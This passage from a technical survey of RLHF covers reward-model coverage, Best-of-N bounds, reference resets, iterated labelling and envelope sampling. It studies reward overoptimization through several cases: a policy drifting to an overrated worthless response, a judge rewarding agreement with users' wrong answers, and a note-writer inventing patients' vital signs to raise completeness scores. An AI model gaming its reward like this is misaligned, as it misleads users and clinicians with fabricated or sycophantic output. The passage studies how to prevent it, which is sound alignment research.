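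Generative reward models may generalize better beyond their training data. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tests critics, which estimate how well an attempt at a problem will turn out, on problems increasingly unlike their training data. A generative critic, which produces its estimate as text, had a modestly lower mean squared error than a conventional critic on familiar mathematics problems. On the harder AIME24 competition problems, its error was less than half the conventional critic's. Halving the squared error reduces the bound $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ as much as halving the coverage coefficient does. But the critics judged mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and the result may not hold for matters of taste. Razin and colleagues find that their main conclusions about explicit reward models also hold for generative ones that score a response by the probability of answering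 "Yes" when asked whether it is good.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result?

All these tests average over responses chosen in advance, but optimization changes which responses the policy produces. A more direct test is to optimize against many reward models and see whether the more accurate ones produce better policies.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how well it works in Best-of-N. In the benchmark, a reward model picks the one correct response out of four, mostly on prompts that no earlier benchmark had used. For Best-of-N, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, generated 16 responses per question, and each of 113 reward models chose among them. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. This is some evidence that accuracy carries over, but Best-of-16 is mild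 optimization, with a density ratio of at most 16.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge by an individual's preferences, finds a much weaker link between benchmark scores and Best-of-N results. The rank correlation is 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for two rival benchmarks. All the rank correlations it reports in this comparison are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it ranked only six reward models. With so few models, even the highest correlation, 0.37, could easily be due to chance.

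Malik and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that can move much further from the reference policy. They used 17 reward models and started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, about as good as the 60.3 that DPO had achieved with the same preference data. The PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each training run, so they wouldn't show a decline later in training.

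Results did drop sharply when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO, as one would expect from poor coverage. They dropped even more when the reward model started from a different language model than the policy did. For example, reward models built on Llama Instruct scored near the top of the benchmark but often failed to improve the Tulu policy at all, even with a weaker KL penalty. Where such reward models had the same labels as the successful ones, label coverage can't explain the failure. A high score on other models' responses didn't guarantee that a reward model would extend those labels correctly to the responses of the policy it was training.

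## The case that pretraining supplies the coverage

The barrier view's third premise, that the data hardly cover the policies developers hope to reach, rests mainly on the fact that density ratios multiply over the tokens of a response. But that calculation applies to one particular response, and a developer rarely needs a particular one. A math problem has a vast number of correct solutions, so a pretrained model could produce a correct one 20% of the time even if each has a probability of $10^{-30}$.

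In the Best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues cite evidence that standard language models cover good responses well on common tasks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage a central premise of post-training. If this premise holds, the lower bounds remain true, but the loss they force is small.

### How often the model already succeeds

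Let $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest true reward. The response coverage of a policy is

$$C_{\text{resp}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right],$$

the expected number of draws until the first optimal response, averaged over prompts. Large values again mean poor coverage. The measure is closely related to the coverage coefficient. Consider a comparator that gives only optimal responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy. Its coverage coefficient is exactly the response coverage of the reference policy.

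With an exact reward, Best-of-N fails only if none of its $N$ draws is optimal. If each draw succeeds with probability $p$, that happens with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $1/(pN)$. Averaging over prompts bounds the failure rate by $C_{\text{resp}}/N$, so a developer who tolerates a failure rate of $\delta$ needs at most $C_{\text{resp}}/\delta$ draws. For a failure rate of 5%:

| Success rate per draw | Response coverage | Draws that the bound asks for | Draws needed if all prompts are equally hard |
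|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,995 |

When the reward has to be learned, how much the lower bounds matter depends on how often the model already succeeds. By the $\sqrt{C/N}$ law, reducing regret to 0.1 takes on the order of 500 comparisons for the model that succeeds one time in five and 100,000 for the model that succeeds one time in a thousand. Both are far fewer than the hundred million needed when $C$ is a million, but the argument that pretraining supplies the coverage is much more convincing for the first model than for the second.

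Hard prompts dominate the average. If the model succeeds 20% of the time on 99 prompts out of 100 and once in a million tries on the last, its response coverage is about 10,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) relates the spread of difficulty to the benefit of repeated sampling by proving that, for large $k$, the failure rate after $k$ draws falls as $k^{-b}$ exactly when the density of success rates $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the power law from the same condition on hard problems.

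If success rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, then $b = 1$ and the failure rate after $k$ draws is $1/(k+1)$. That is about 1% after 100 draws, low enough for most developers. Yet the average of $1/p$ is infinite, because a few nearly impossible prompts dominate it. Response coverage can therefore look hopeless even when Best-of-N works well.

### Measuring the tail instead of the average

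Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, avoid this problem with the coverage profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \ge M\right].$$

This is the share of the comparator's responses that are at least $M$ times as likely under the comparator as under the reference policy. In the example with uniform success rates, the share is $1/M$ for the comparator that gives only correct answers, or 1% at $M = 100$. Chen and colleagues prove that when the reward is exact and either 0 or 1, Best-of-N does well with about $M$ draws if and only if this share is low.

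Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a slightly smaller measure, the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence:

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \max\big(0,\; \pi(y \mid x) - M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence is the probability that the comparator would lose if its density ratios were capped at $M$. Suppose a comparator behaves like the reference policy 99% of the time, and otherwise gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries. Its coverage coefficient is about 100,000, which is too large for the usual bound to be useful. But at $M = 100$ its $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence is only 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, giving up that rare response lowers the expected reward by at most 0.01, and the reference policy covers everything else almost perfectly.

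This approach also helps with tasks that have no right answer. The single best essay on a subject may be so rare that response coverage is useless, but a developer can instead aim for the best 1% of the reference policy's essays. If there are no ties in quality, a policy that gives only those essays has a moderate coverage coefficient of 100, however long they are, and beats the reference policy in 99.5% of comparisons. Whether pretraining has done enough then depends on how good that top 1% is, which no coverage coefficient measures.

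Sriraman and Block study win rate, the share of comparisons that a policy wins against the reference policy. For Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model, their regret bound has a tail term that shrinks with $N$ and an error term that grows with it. Up to a logarithm, the error term is $N$ times the share of response pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. With 5% of pairs in the wrong order, the bound gives no guarantee at 20 draws. They also propose returning a random response from the top $1/M$ of the draws, and the bound for this method doesn't worsen as the number of draws grows. Win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing response is, though, so a disastrous response counts the same as a slightly inferior one.

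### Why next-token prediction gives good coverage

None of this explains why a pretrained model should cover good responses in the first place. Pretraining fits a model $\hat\pi$ to text from a data distribution $\pi_D$ by maximizing the likelihood of each next token. The natural measure of success is the KL divergence from $\pi_D$ to $\hat\pi$, and it gives a discouraging answer. For any $M$ of at least $e$,

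$$\mathrm{Cov}_M(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(M/e)}.$$

The divergence adds up over tokens, so a model that is off by only 0.01 nats per token is off by 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. $M$ would then have to be about $10^{44}$ to guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of the data distribution's responses. The barrier view makes the same argument about long responses.

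Chen and colleagues show that coverage can be far better than this bound suggests. Suppose one type of response appears on average once in 1,000 examples, and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the training set doesn't include this response. If it doesn't, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the response zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the model has missed only 0.1% of the data distribution, so the coverage profile is 0.001 at every $M$.

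The general argument is that log-likelihood penalizes omissions. An example whose probability is $M$ times too low under the model lowers the log-likelihood by $\log M$ relative to the true distribution. If a model underrates 5% of 10,000 examples by a factor of 1,000, it loses about 3,450 nats. It could still have the highest likelihood only if it made up that loss by overfitting the other examples, and a model class of limited complexity leaves little room for that. The resulting bound, Theorem 4.1, shrinks as the number of examples grows and does not depend explicitly on response length. For a simplified language model with fixed features, the KL divergence can grow in proportion to length while the coverage profile hardly changes. The paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task showed the same contrast, and coverage predicted Best-of-N results better than KL divergence did when $N$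 was large.

This is a good answer to the claim that long responses must be badly covered, but it has conditions. The theorem applies to the exact maximum-likelihood fit, and Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can still worsen with length under plain stochastic gradient descent. (Normalizing the gradients removes that dependence in their simplified model.) They also assume that the model class contains the data distribution, which they relax in some results, and that pretraining and later tasks use the same distribution of prompts.

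The largest assumption is that the data cover the task. If correct responses make up 10% of the data distribution, and the model misses 0.5% of that distribution at level $M/10$, then Best-of-N with about $M$ draws fails around 5% of the time, up to constants. If correct responses are practically absent from the data, there is no reason to expect next-token prediction to supply them. The coverage principle explains how a model gets coverage from its training text, but it doesn't show that the text contains what a developer wants, which is most doubtful for new tasks.

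### How training can lose good coverage

Best-of-N always samples from the base model (the pretrained model before optimization), so it keeps whatever coverage that model has. Policy-gradient training samples from the policy it is changing. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method on which PPO builds, raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. If good responses become rare during training, they stop influencing it.

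In the 2026 paper on policy optimization, Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the base model starts with good coverage. They call it coverage collapse. Their Theorem 2.1 uses a problem with one prompt and a target regret $\tau$ of at most 1/64:

| Response | True reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $1$ | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | $1 - 3\tau$ | 1/3 |
| About $1/\tau$ worthless ones, together | $0$ | 1/2 |

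The response coverage of the base model is 6. Each response $y$ has its own parameter $\theta_y$, its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$, and training uses exact rewards and exact gradients. Without a KL penalty, each step with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the parameters by

$$\alpha \, \pi(y)\big(r^\star(y) - J(\pi)\big).$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ causes the problem. At the start, the best response and the runner-up both beat the average reward by about 0.5, but the runner-up is twice as likely, so its parameter rises twice as fast. This makes the runner-up even more likely and widens its lead over the best response. Average reward keeps rising because the worthless responses are losing probability, but the best response eventually loses almost all its probability too.

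Theorem 2.1 holds for any learning rate up to 1/5 and any strength of KL penalty to the base model, including none. If the regret is at most $\tau$ from step $T$ onwards, then at some earlier step $t$

$$C_{\text{resp}}(\pi_t) = \exp\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\tau})\big), \qquad T = \Omega\left(\frac{C_{\text{resp}}(\pi_t)}{\alpha\sqrt{\tau}}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ and $\Omega$ leave out constant factors. With the constants in the full proof, a target of $\tau = 0.0001$ means that the best response falls from a probability of 1/6 to less than one in 10 billion. Even at the highest learning rate, training then needs at least 57 billion steps. Best-of-N would find the best response with 95% probability in 17 draws.

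A KL penalty to the base model gives little protection here. The base model makes the runner-up twice as likely as the best response, so the penalty has to be weak enough for the policy to reverse that order. For $\tau = 0.0001$, $\beta$ can be at most about 0.0002. Even at that maximum, a billionfold fall in the best response's probability raises its effective reward by only about 0.004, and the gradient multiplies this by a probability that is already close to zero.

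During the long stall, the policy gives the runner-up almost every time, and its regret is only $3\tau$, or 0.0003. By the theorem, that last bit of reward can take exponentially long to reach. Huang and colleagues also ran an example with a larger gap, where the runner-up is worth 0.8 and the best response has a base probability of 1/16. REINFORCE first reached a reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps, which is slow but not prohibitively so.

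The collapse is a failure of the optimizer, since the base model readily gives the best response and the reward identifies it perfectly. It isn't overoptimization, because true reward rises throughout the collapse phase. So even if pretraining supplies a moderate coverage coefficient, a standard training method may not reach the good results that this coverage makes possible.

### Why resetting the reference helps

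Huang and colleagues propose penalizing distance from a recent version of the policy instead of the base model. Each round of training takes the current policy as the new reference, then optimizes reward with a strong KL penalty toward it. The policy can't move far in any one round, but the small moves accumulate over rounds.

If every round finds the exact solution, then after $t$ rounds

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r^\star(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\beta \log C_{\text{resp}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{t},$$

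where $\pi^\star$ is an optimal policy. The best response gains on every other response in every round, so its probability never falls. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the base model's response coverage. With $\beta = 1$ and a target regret of 0.01, a model that succeeds 20% of the time needs 161 rounds, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs 691. In the example with the runner-up worth 0.8, resetting every 100 steps reached a reward of 0.99 in 2,911 steps, and resetting every 10 steps took 520.

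Real training only approximates each round's solution. Theorem 3.1 shows that if the errors are small enough, the regret bound grows only slightly, and on most prompts every policy along the way gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did. But the errors must be very small. For a response coverage of 6, $\beta = 1$ and a target regret of 0.01, the KL error in each round can be at most about 6 billionths of a nat. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per batch, so the theorem supports the idea of resetting more than it guarantees that current practice works. Their full guarantees, which also bound the number of samples and gradient steps, hold for policies with fixed features and for single responses, not for long interactions.

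### Rare bad responses that score well

All these guarantees for resets assume that training uses the true reward. With a learned reward model, good coverage of good responses does not remove rare bad ones that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose the base model gives a good response, worth 0.9, 20% of the time. Once in 10,000 tries it gives a worthless response that the reward model scores 1. Everything else is worth 0, and all other scores are exactly right. The root-mean-square error is 0.01, and the comparator that gives only good responses has a coverage coefficient of 5. The reward model's average mistake about that comparator is therefore at most $\sqrt{5} \times 0.01$, or about 0.02, and a pessimistic method could do nearly as well as the comparator. Exact optimization with resets and $\beta = 1$ does this instead:

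| Rounds | Probability of the overrated response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.14% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 6.9% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.99 | 0.07 |

This is a clear case of overoptimization, despite excellent coverage and a very accurate reward model. Resets are useful because the highest-scoring response gains probability in every round, but here that response is the wrong one. Good coverage removes the argument that failure is unavoidable, but a developer still needs a cautious optimizer, early stopping or labels for the rare bad responses.

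### How far resets carry the policy

A fixed KL penalty keeps a policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained, but resetting the reference means the policy can drift away from them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, with exact optimization, $k$ rounds at penalty $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta/k$. The 100 rounds in the table are therefore equivalent to a fixed penalty with $\beta = 0.01$.

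*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a consequence of this kind of drift, in which the policy moves away from the model whose responses trained the reward model. If so, resets should make overoptimization worse, but the one direct test complicates this inference. In the RLHF experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, resets and a lower fixed $\beta$ had equivalent effects on the reward model's score, as the derivation predicts, but true reward was significantly higher with resets. The derivation can't explain this difference, and the paper looks for the cause in the dynamics of optimization.

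So the route a policy takes seems to matter as well as how far it goes. But the comparison was with an equally weak fixed penalty, so it doesn't show that resets are safer than staying close to the original reference. Huang and colleagues mention that the developers of DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, reset its reference whenever they retrained the reward model. If the retraining uses labels on the current policy's responses, the reward model can keep up with the policy, but learning is no longer offline.

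## The case for choosing what to label

A developer who can pay for more labels can also decide which responses people label. Coverage is then a design choice, and the barrier view's fifth premise, that nobody collects new labels, no longer holds.

The earlier example of a rare overrated response shows how much choosing what to label can help. A person would have to read about 10,000 of the base model's responses to see it once. After 100 rounds of optimization, the policy produces almost nothing else, so anyone who reads two or three of its responses will almost certainly see the problem. A handful of labels can then correct the reward model's error.

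The lower bounds still hold when developers choose what to label, because they concern what a learner can do with a fixed dataset. New labels create a new dataset with different coverage. The bounds then apply to that dataset and still limit what a developer can guarantee before the next batch of labels arrives.

### New responses without new labels

Papers on preference learning often call a method online if it generates new responses during training, even when a fixed reward model scores them and nobody labels them. Such a method still counts as offline here. But generating new responses does reduce the coverage a method needs, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows by comparing DPO with ordinary RLHF.

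Suppose there are three possible responses and the reference policy produces only the first two. Comparisons between those two determine the ratio of their probabilities under the DPO policy, but not their total. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the DPO policy's implied rewards are 0.05 too low on both, their total probability is only 61%, and the other 39% goes to the unlabelled third response. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail like this whenever the reference policy leaves out some response, however small the error on the others. They also prove a guarantee for DPO, but it depends on the largest density ratio of any possible policy, which is enormous for a language model.

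RLHF with a separate reward model generates responses from the current policy and applies the KL penalty to them, so the third response incurs a penalty as soon as the policy starts to produce it. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the exact solution has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$, and the data need to cover only the policies within that distance. This condition is weaker but still demanding, because policies within that distance can have very large density ratios. For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for standard RLHF.

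Their own method, HyPO, trains on the old comparisons, as DPO does, and adds a KL penalty on newly generated responses. On the TL;DR summarization task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same labels for both methods, and GPT-4 as judge, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference policy, 49 nats away compared with DPO's 69.

However, coverage may not be why online methods do better. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Tang and others in which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap. Nguyen and colleagues suspect DPO's loss function instead, because it acts like a KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference policy. Either way, the paper's improvement comes from using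 old labels better, so it supports the algorithmic explanation of overoptimization more than it supports collecting new labels.

### Labelling in rounds

Iterated RLHF collects new labels by repeating the whole RLHF process several times. In each round, people compare responses from the latest policy, and the developer trains a new reward model, usually on the old comparisons as well as the new ones.

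The rounds help because several small policy changes are easier to cover than one large one. Suppose a developer's target policy gives some kind of response 10,000 times as often as the reference policy does. With labels from the reference policy alone, the density ratio is 10,000. If the developer reaches the target in four rounds, and no response becomes more than ten times as likely in any of them, the ratio is at most 10 for labels from the latest policy and at most 40 for the pooled labels from all four rounds.

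Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure with simulated labels. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the responses in place of people and measured true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters and the learned reward models had 70 million. Each of the four rounds used new comparisons for 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of PPO under a very weak KL penalty. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

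In the first round, true reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round this no longer happened. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by then the pooled reward model had four times as many labels as the first one, and more labels reduce overoptimization wherever they come from. A better test of coverage is the setting that used only the latest round's labels, as many as in the first round. It also prevented the collapse, which suggests that it matters which responses people label, and not just how many. (This setting had only four runs.)

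Gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every setting. In each round, the reward model's scores still diverged from the true reward when the policy moved far enough.

New labels also repaired reward models more easily than policies. The most reliable approach was to restart each round's optimization from the original fine-tuned model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its responses had become much less varied. A developer using iterated RLHF as a safeguard should therefore keep the original fine-tuned model as well as the old labels.

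### Exploring on purpose

Iterated RLHF gets labels only on responses that one of its successive policies produces. If the reward model underrates an excellent response that is already rare, optimization makes it even rarer, and nobody ever labels it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can go on for a very long time. They study online DPO, which refits the policy after each new comparison of two of its own responses. Even with only two possible responses, there is a reference policy for which online DPO is likely to have a regret of at least 1/8 throughout the first

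$$\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. (The regret here includes the KL penalty, and $\beta$ has to be below about 0.087.) With $\beta = 0.01$ this is about 134,000 rounds. The reference policy gives the better response so rarely that it never comes up for comparison.

Their remedy, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. Each comparison pairs one response from the current policy with one response $\tilde y$ from the reference policy, and the loss function has an extra term:

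$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi \left\{ \alpha \sum_{i \le t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \; + \; \text{DPO loss on all comparisons so far} \right\}.$$

The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives, which pushes the policy towards unfamiliar ones. This is a form of optimism, because a DPO policy that gives familiar responses less probability than their rewards seem to justify acts as if better ones exist. The policy improves if they do, and otherwise the next labels correct the error.

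The guarantee for XPO doesn't depend on how well the reference policy covers anything. It depends on coverability, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define as the best coverage that any data distribution could provide:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \max_y \; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

In the earlier example with tables and dialogues, a policy that gives only tables has a density ratio of 100. A dataset with half tables and half dialogues would reduce the ratio to 2, both for that policy and for one that gives only dialogues. If those are the only policies considered, the coverability is 2. XPO isn't given this ideal dataset in advance, but its regret after $T$ comparisons is still of the order of $\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}/T}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards.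 The bound has the usual square-root form, with 2 in place of 100, so reaching the same regret takes about a fiftieth of the labels.

Coverability is a condition on all the policies in the class. Single-policy coverage is enough for pessimistic offline methods, but not here. The best policy's own responses always cover it perfectly, so the existence of a dataset with good coverage doesn't help anyone find that policy.

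The practical evidence for XPO is thin. After three rounds of training, a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 with XPO and 27.3% with DPO, which lacks XPO's extra term. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that results on these benchmarks can vary by 3 to 4 points between runs, so the gains could be noise. A preference model also supplied all the labels. And the theory assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as $\beta$ gets smaller.

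### Labelling wherever an optimized policy might go

Exploration and iterated RLHF both take many rounds. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask how to choose the responses when there is only one batch of expert labels. Their surrogate is usually a judge, a language model that scores responses according to written criteria. The method, called envelope sampling, has four steps:

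1. Optimize the reference policy against the judge. The result is the judge-optimized policy, $\pi_j$.
2. Use it to draw $n$ responses from a chosen distribution $\rho$, and have experts label them.
3. Correct the judge with these labels.
4. Discard $\pi_j$ and optimize the reference policy against the corrected judge.

Write $\tilde r$ for the corrected judge's score and $\pi_f$ for the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective when the reward is $f$. The regret compares the final policy $\pi_{\tilde r}$ with $\pi_{r^\star}$, the policy that the true reward would have produced, and includes the KL penalty on both sides. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds it by

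$$\text{Regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta} \cdot \underbrace{\max_{0 \le t \le 1} \max_y \frac{\pi_{r_t}(y)}{\rho(y)}}_{\text{coverage factor}} \cdot \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \rho}\big[r^\star(y) - \tilde r(y)\big]}_{\text{recalibration error}}, \qquad r_t = (1-t)\,\tilde r + t\, r^\star.$$

In the proof, the regret equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\tilde r} \,\|\, \pi_{r^\star})$. This divergence is a weighted sum of the judge's remaining error under each policy on the path from $\pi_{\tilde r}$ to $\pi_{r^\star}$. Each of those errors is at most the error under the labeling distribution $\rho$ times the largest density ratio.

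Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the recalibration error is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical mistake of 0.05. The bound is then 0.05 with a coverage factor of 4 and 1.25 with a factor of 100. More labels reduce the recalibration error, but only a better choice of $\rho$ reduces the coverage factor.

The difficulty is that the factor depends on the true reward, which nobody knows. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore take a set $\mathcal{F}$ of rewards that might be the true one and look for the $\rho$ with the smallest worst-case factor over the set. The answer, an application of a 1987 theorem by Shtarkov, is the envelope distribution:

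$$\rho^\star(y) \;\propto\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \pi_f(y).$$

The distribution $\rho^\star$ assigns labels to each response in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible optimized policy would give it. The ratio of that highest probability to $\rho^\star$ is then the same for every response, and it equals the sum of the highest probabilities over all responses. Any other distribution gives some response less probability than $\rho^\star$ does, which makes the ratio for that response larger. The sum is therefore the smallest possible factor, and it is the coverability of the policies $\pi_f$. In the example with tables and dialogues, $\rho^\star$ for the two single-format policies is half tables and half dialogues.

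To make the envelope computable, the paper assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie close to the original judge. The difference from the judge may have a standard deviation of at most $M$ on the judge-optimized policy's responses, and may vary by at most $S$ between any two responses. Under this assumption the envelope is a reweighted version of $\pi_j$:

$$\rho^\star(y) \propto \pi_j(y)\, w(\pi_j(y)), \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(s) = \min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\, S\right\}.$$

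For $S/\beta = 5$, and $M$ large enough not to matter, the weights are as follows.

| Probability under the judge-optimized policy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 1% | 60 |
| One in a million | 148 |

The first response is 50 times as likely as the second under $\pi_j$, but only 1.7 times as likely under the envelope. Envelope sampling therefore draws responses that the optimizer makes common, and also responses that a small change in the judge would have made common.

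One way to draw from the envelope is to sample from $\pi_j$ and accept each response with a probability proportional to its weight. This requires no further training, but it can be very slow when $S/\beta$ is large. In one of the paper's small simulations, accepting one response would take 240,000 tries on average. The alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for rare responses. This worked on small problems with a known answer, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a language model.

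### A hundred rare bad outputs

A simple model in the paper shows how many labels the choice of $\rho$ can save. It has one good output with a true reward of 0, which stands for all the equally good ones, and $K$ bad outputs, each with a true reward of −1. The judge scores the good output correctly but gives every bad one a positive score. The base model produces a bad output with probability $\epsilon$, spread evenly over all $K$. An expert's label corrects the judge only on the labelled output, so the developer has to find all the bad outputs one by one.

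Theorem 6 assumes strong enough optimization to expose the judge's errors. If $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure, base-model labels still fail, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

$$n \le \frac{K}{2\epsilon} \log\frac{K}{8\log(1/\delta)},$$

whereas envelope labels succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$n \ge 2(K+1)\log\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

For $K = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,540 envelope labels are enough, but about 7,100 base-model labels are still too few because they leave at least 12 of the bad outputs unlabelled. At the weakest optimization that the theorem allows, those 12 raise the share of bad outputs from 1% to more than 10%. The share exceeds 90% if the KL penalty is half as strong. With the envelope labels, it falls below 1%.

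These two figures understate the difference, because 7,100 is only a number at which failure can be proved. Finding all 100 bad outputs by sampling from the base model takes about 52,000 draws on average. The theorem also shows that the envelope is close to the best choice. No distribution can succeed with 71 labels or fewer, and the number of labels that any method needs grows as $K \log K$, as it does for the envelope.

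The assumption that labels don't generalize makes the problem much harder than usual. If all 100 bad outputs shared a feature the judge could learn to recognize, a single label might correct every one of them. The base model would still produce one of them only once in 100 tries, so choosing which responses to label would still help, but it would save dozens of labels instead of tens of thousands.

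### Wrong answers and invented vital signs

The first of the paper's two experiments on language models is close to the theoretical model. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered 58 trivia questions, each after a user had suggested a wrong answer. It could choose only between the correct answer and the user's. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. The experimenters computed the optimized policy exactly, without training. Each label corrected the judge's score for one answer to one question.

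Before optimization, the model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the error rate was still 33.5%, but with 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, it was 2.1%. Collecting labels for all 116 answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. This ratio of about 31 is close to the $1/\epsilon$ expected from the theorem for an error rate of 3.1%.

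Counting draws makes the envelope look somewhat better than it is, because an expert wouldn't need to label the same answer twice, and a developer with only 116 possible answers could label them all. Counting distinct labels is fairer. With 58 of the 116 answers labelled, the error was 36.9% for the base model's choice and 19.4% for the envelope's.

The second experiment is more realistic. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' visits, and a slightly larger model judged how complete the notes were. This judge rewarded notes for containing vital signs whether or not the transcript included them. In one visit the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and exact figures for pulse, breathing, temperature and oxygen.

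GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, stood in for physicians and labelled eight notes for each version of the judge. Another model then used those labels to rewrite the judge's criteria, and the note-writing model trained against the new criteria with DPO. The table shows the results after 128 updates, with 192 notes in each trained group.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) | Completeness according to the original judge |
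|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.830 |
| Judge corrected with base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 | 0.852 |

The middle row is a clear case of overoptimization, with completeness rising as quality falls. Envelope labels prevented this, but they didn't clearly improve the notes compared with before training, since the 0.007 gain in quality is well within the margin of error. The 19.8% figure is also imprecise. It corresponds to 38 notes, 26 of them from one of the three training runs, and its 95% interval is 4.7% to 42.2%. But quality fell below its starting point in all three runs with base-model labels. An earlier version of the experiment, with older models and a single run, gave a similar contrast of 17.4% against 0.2%.

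Eight labels could make such a difference because the rewritten criteria apply to every note. Both sets of labels led to new rules against unsupported claims. The rules from envelope notes gave notes with invented vital signs the lowest score, while the rules from base-model notes only reduced or capped the score, which was too weak.

These experiments provide less evidence about the envelope's particular weights. Dandapanthula and colleagues also tried labelling the judge-optimized policy's own responses without reweighting, which amounts to one round of iterated RLHF. In the clinical task, this simpler method produced three or more invented vital signs in 1 of 192 notes after 64 updates, compared with 4 for the envelope and 29 for base-model labels. It also led to fewer unsupported claims than the envelope. However, 17 of the 24 notes each method picked were the same, so the comparison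 could hardly have favored the envelope by much.

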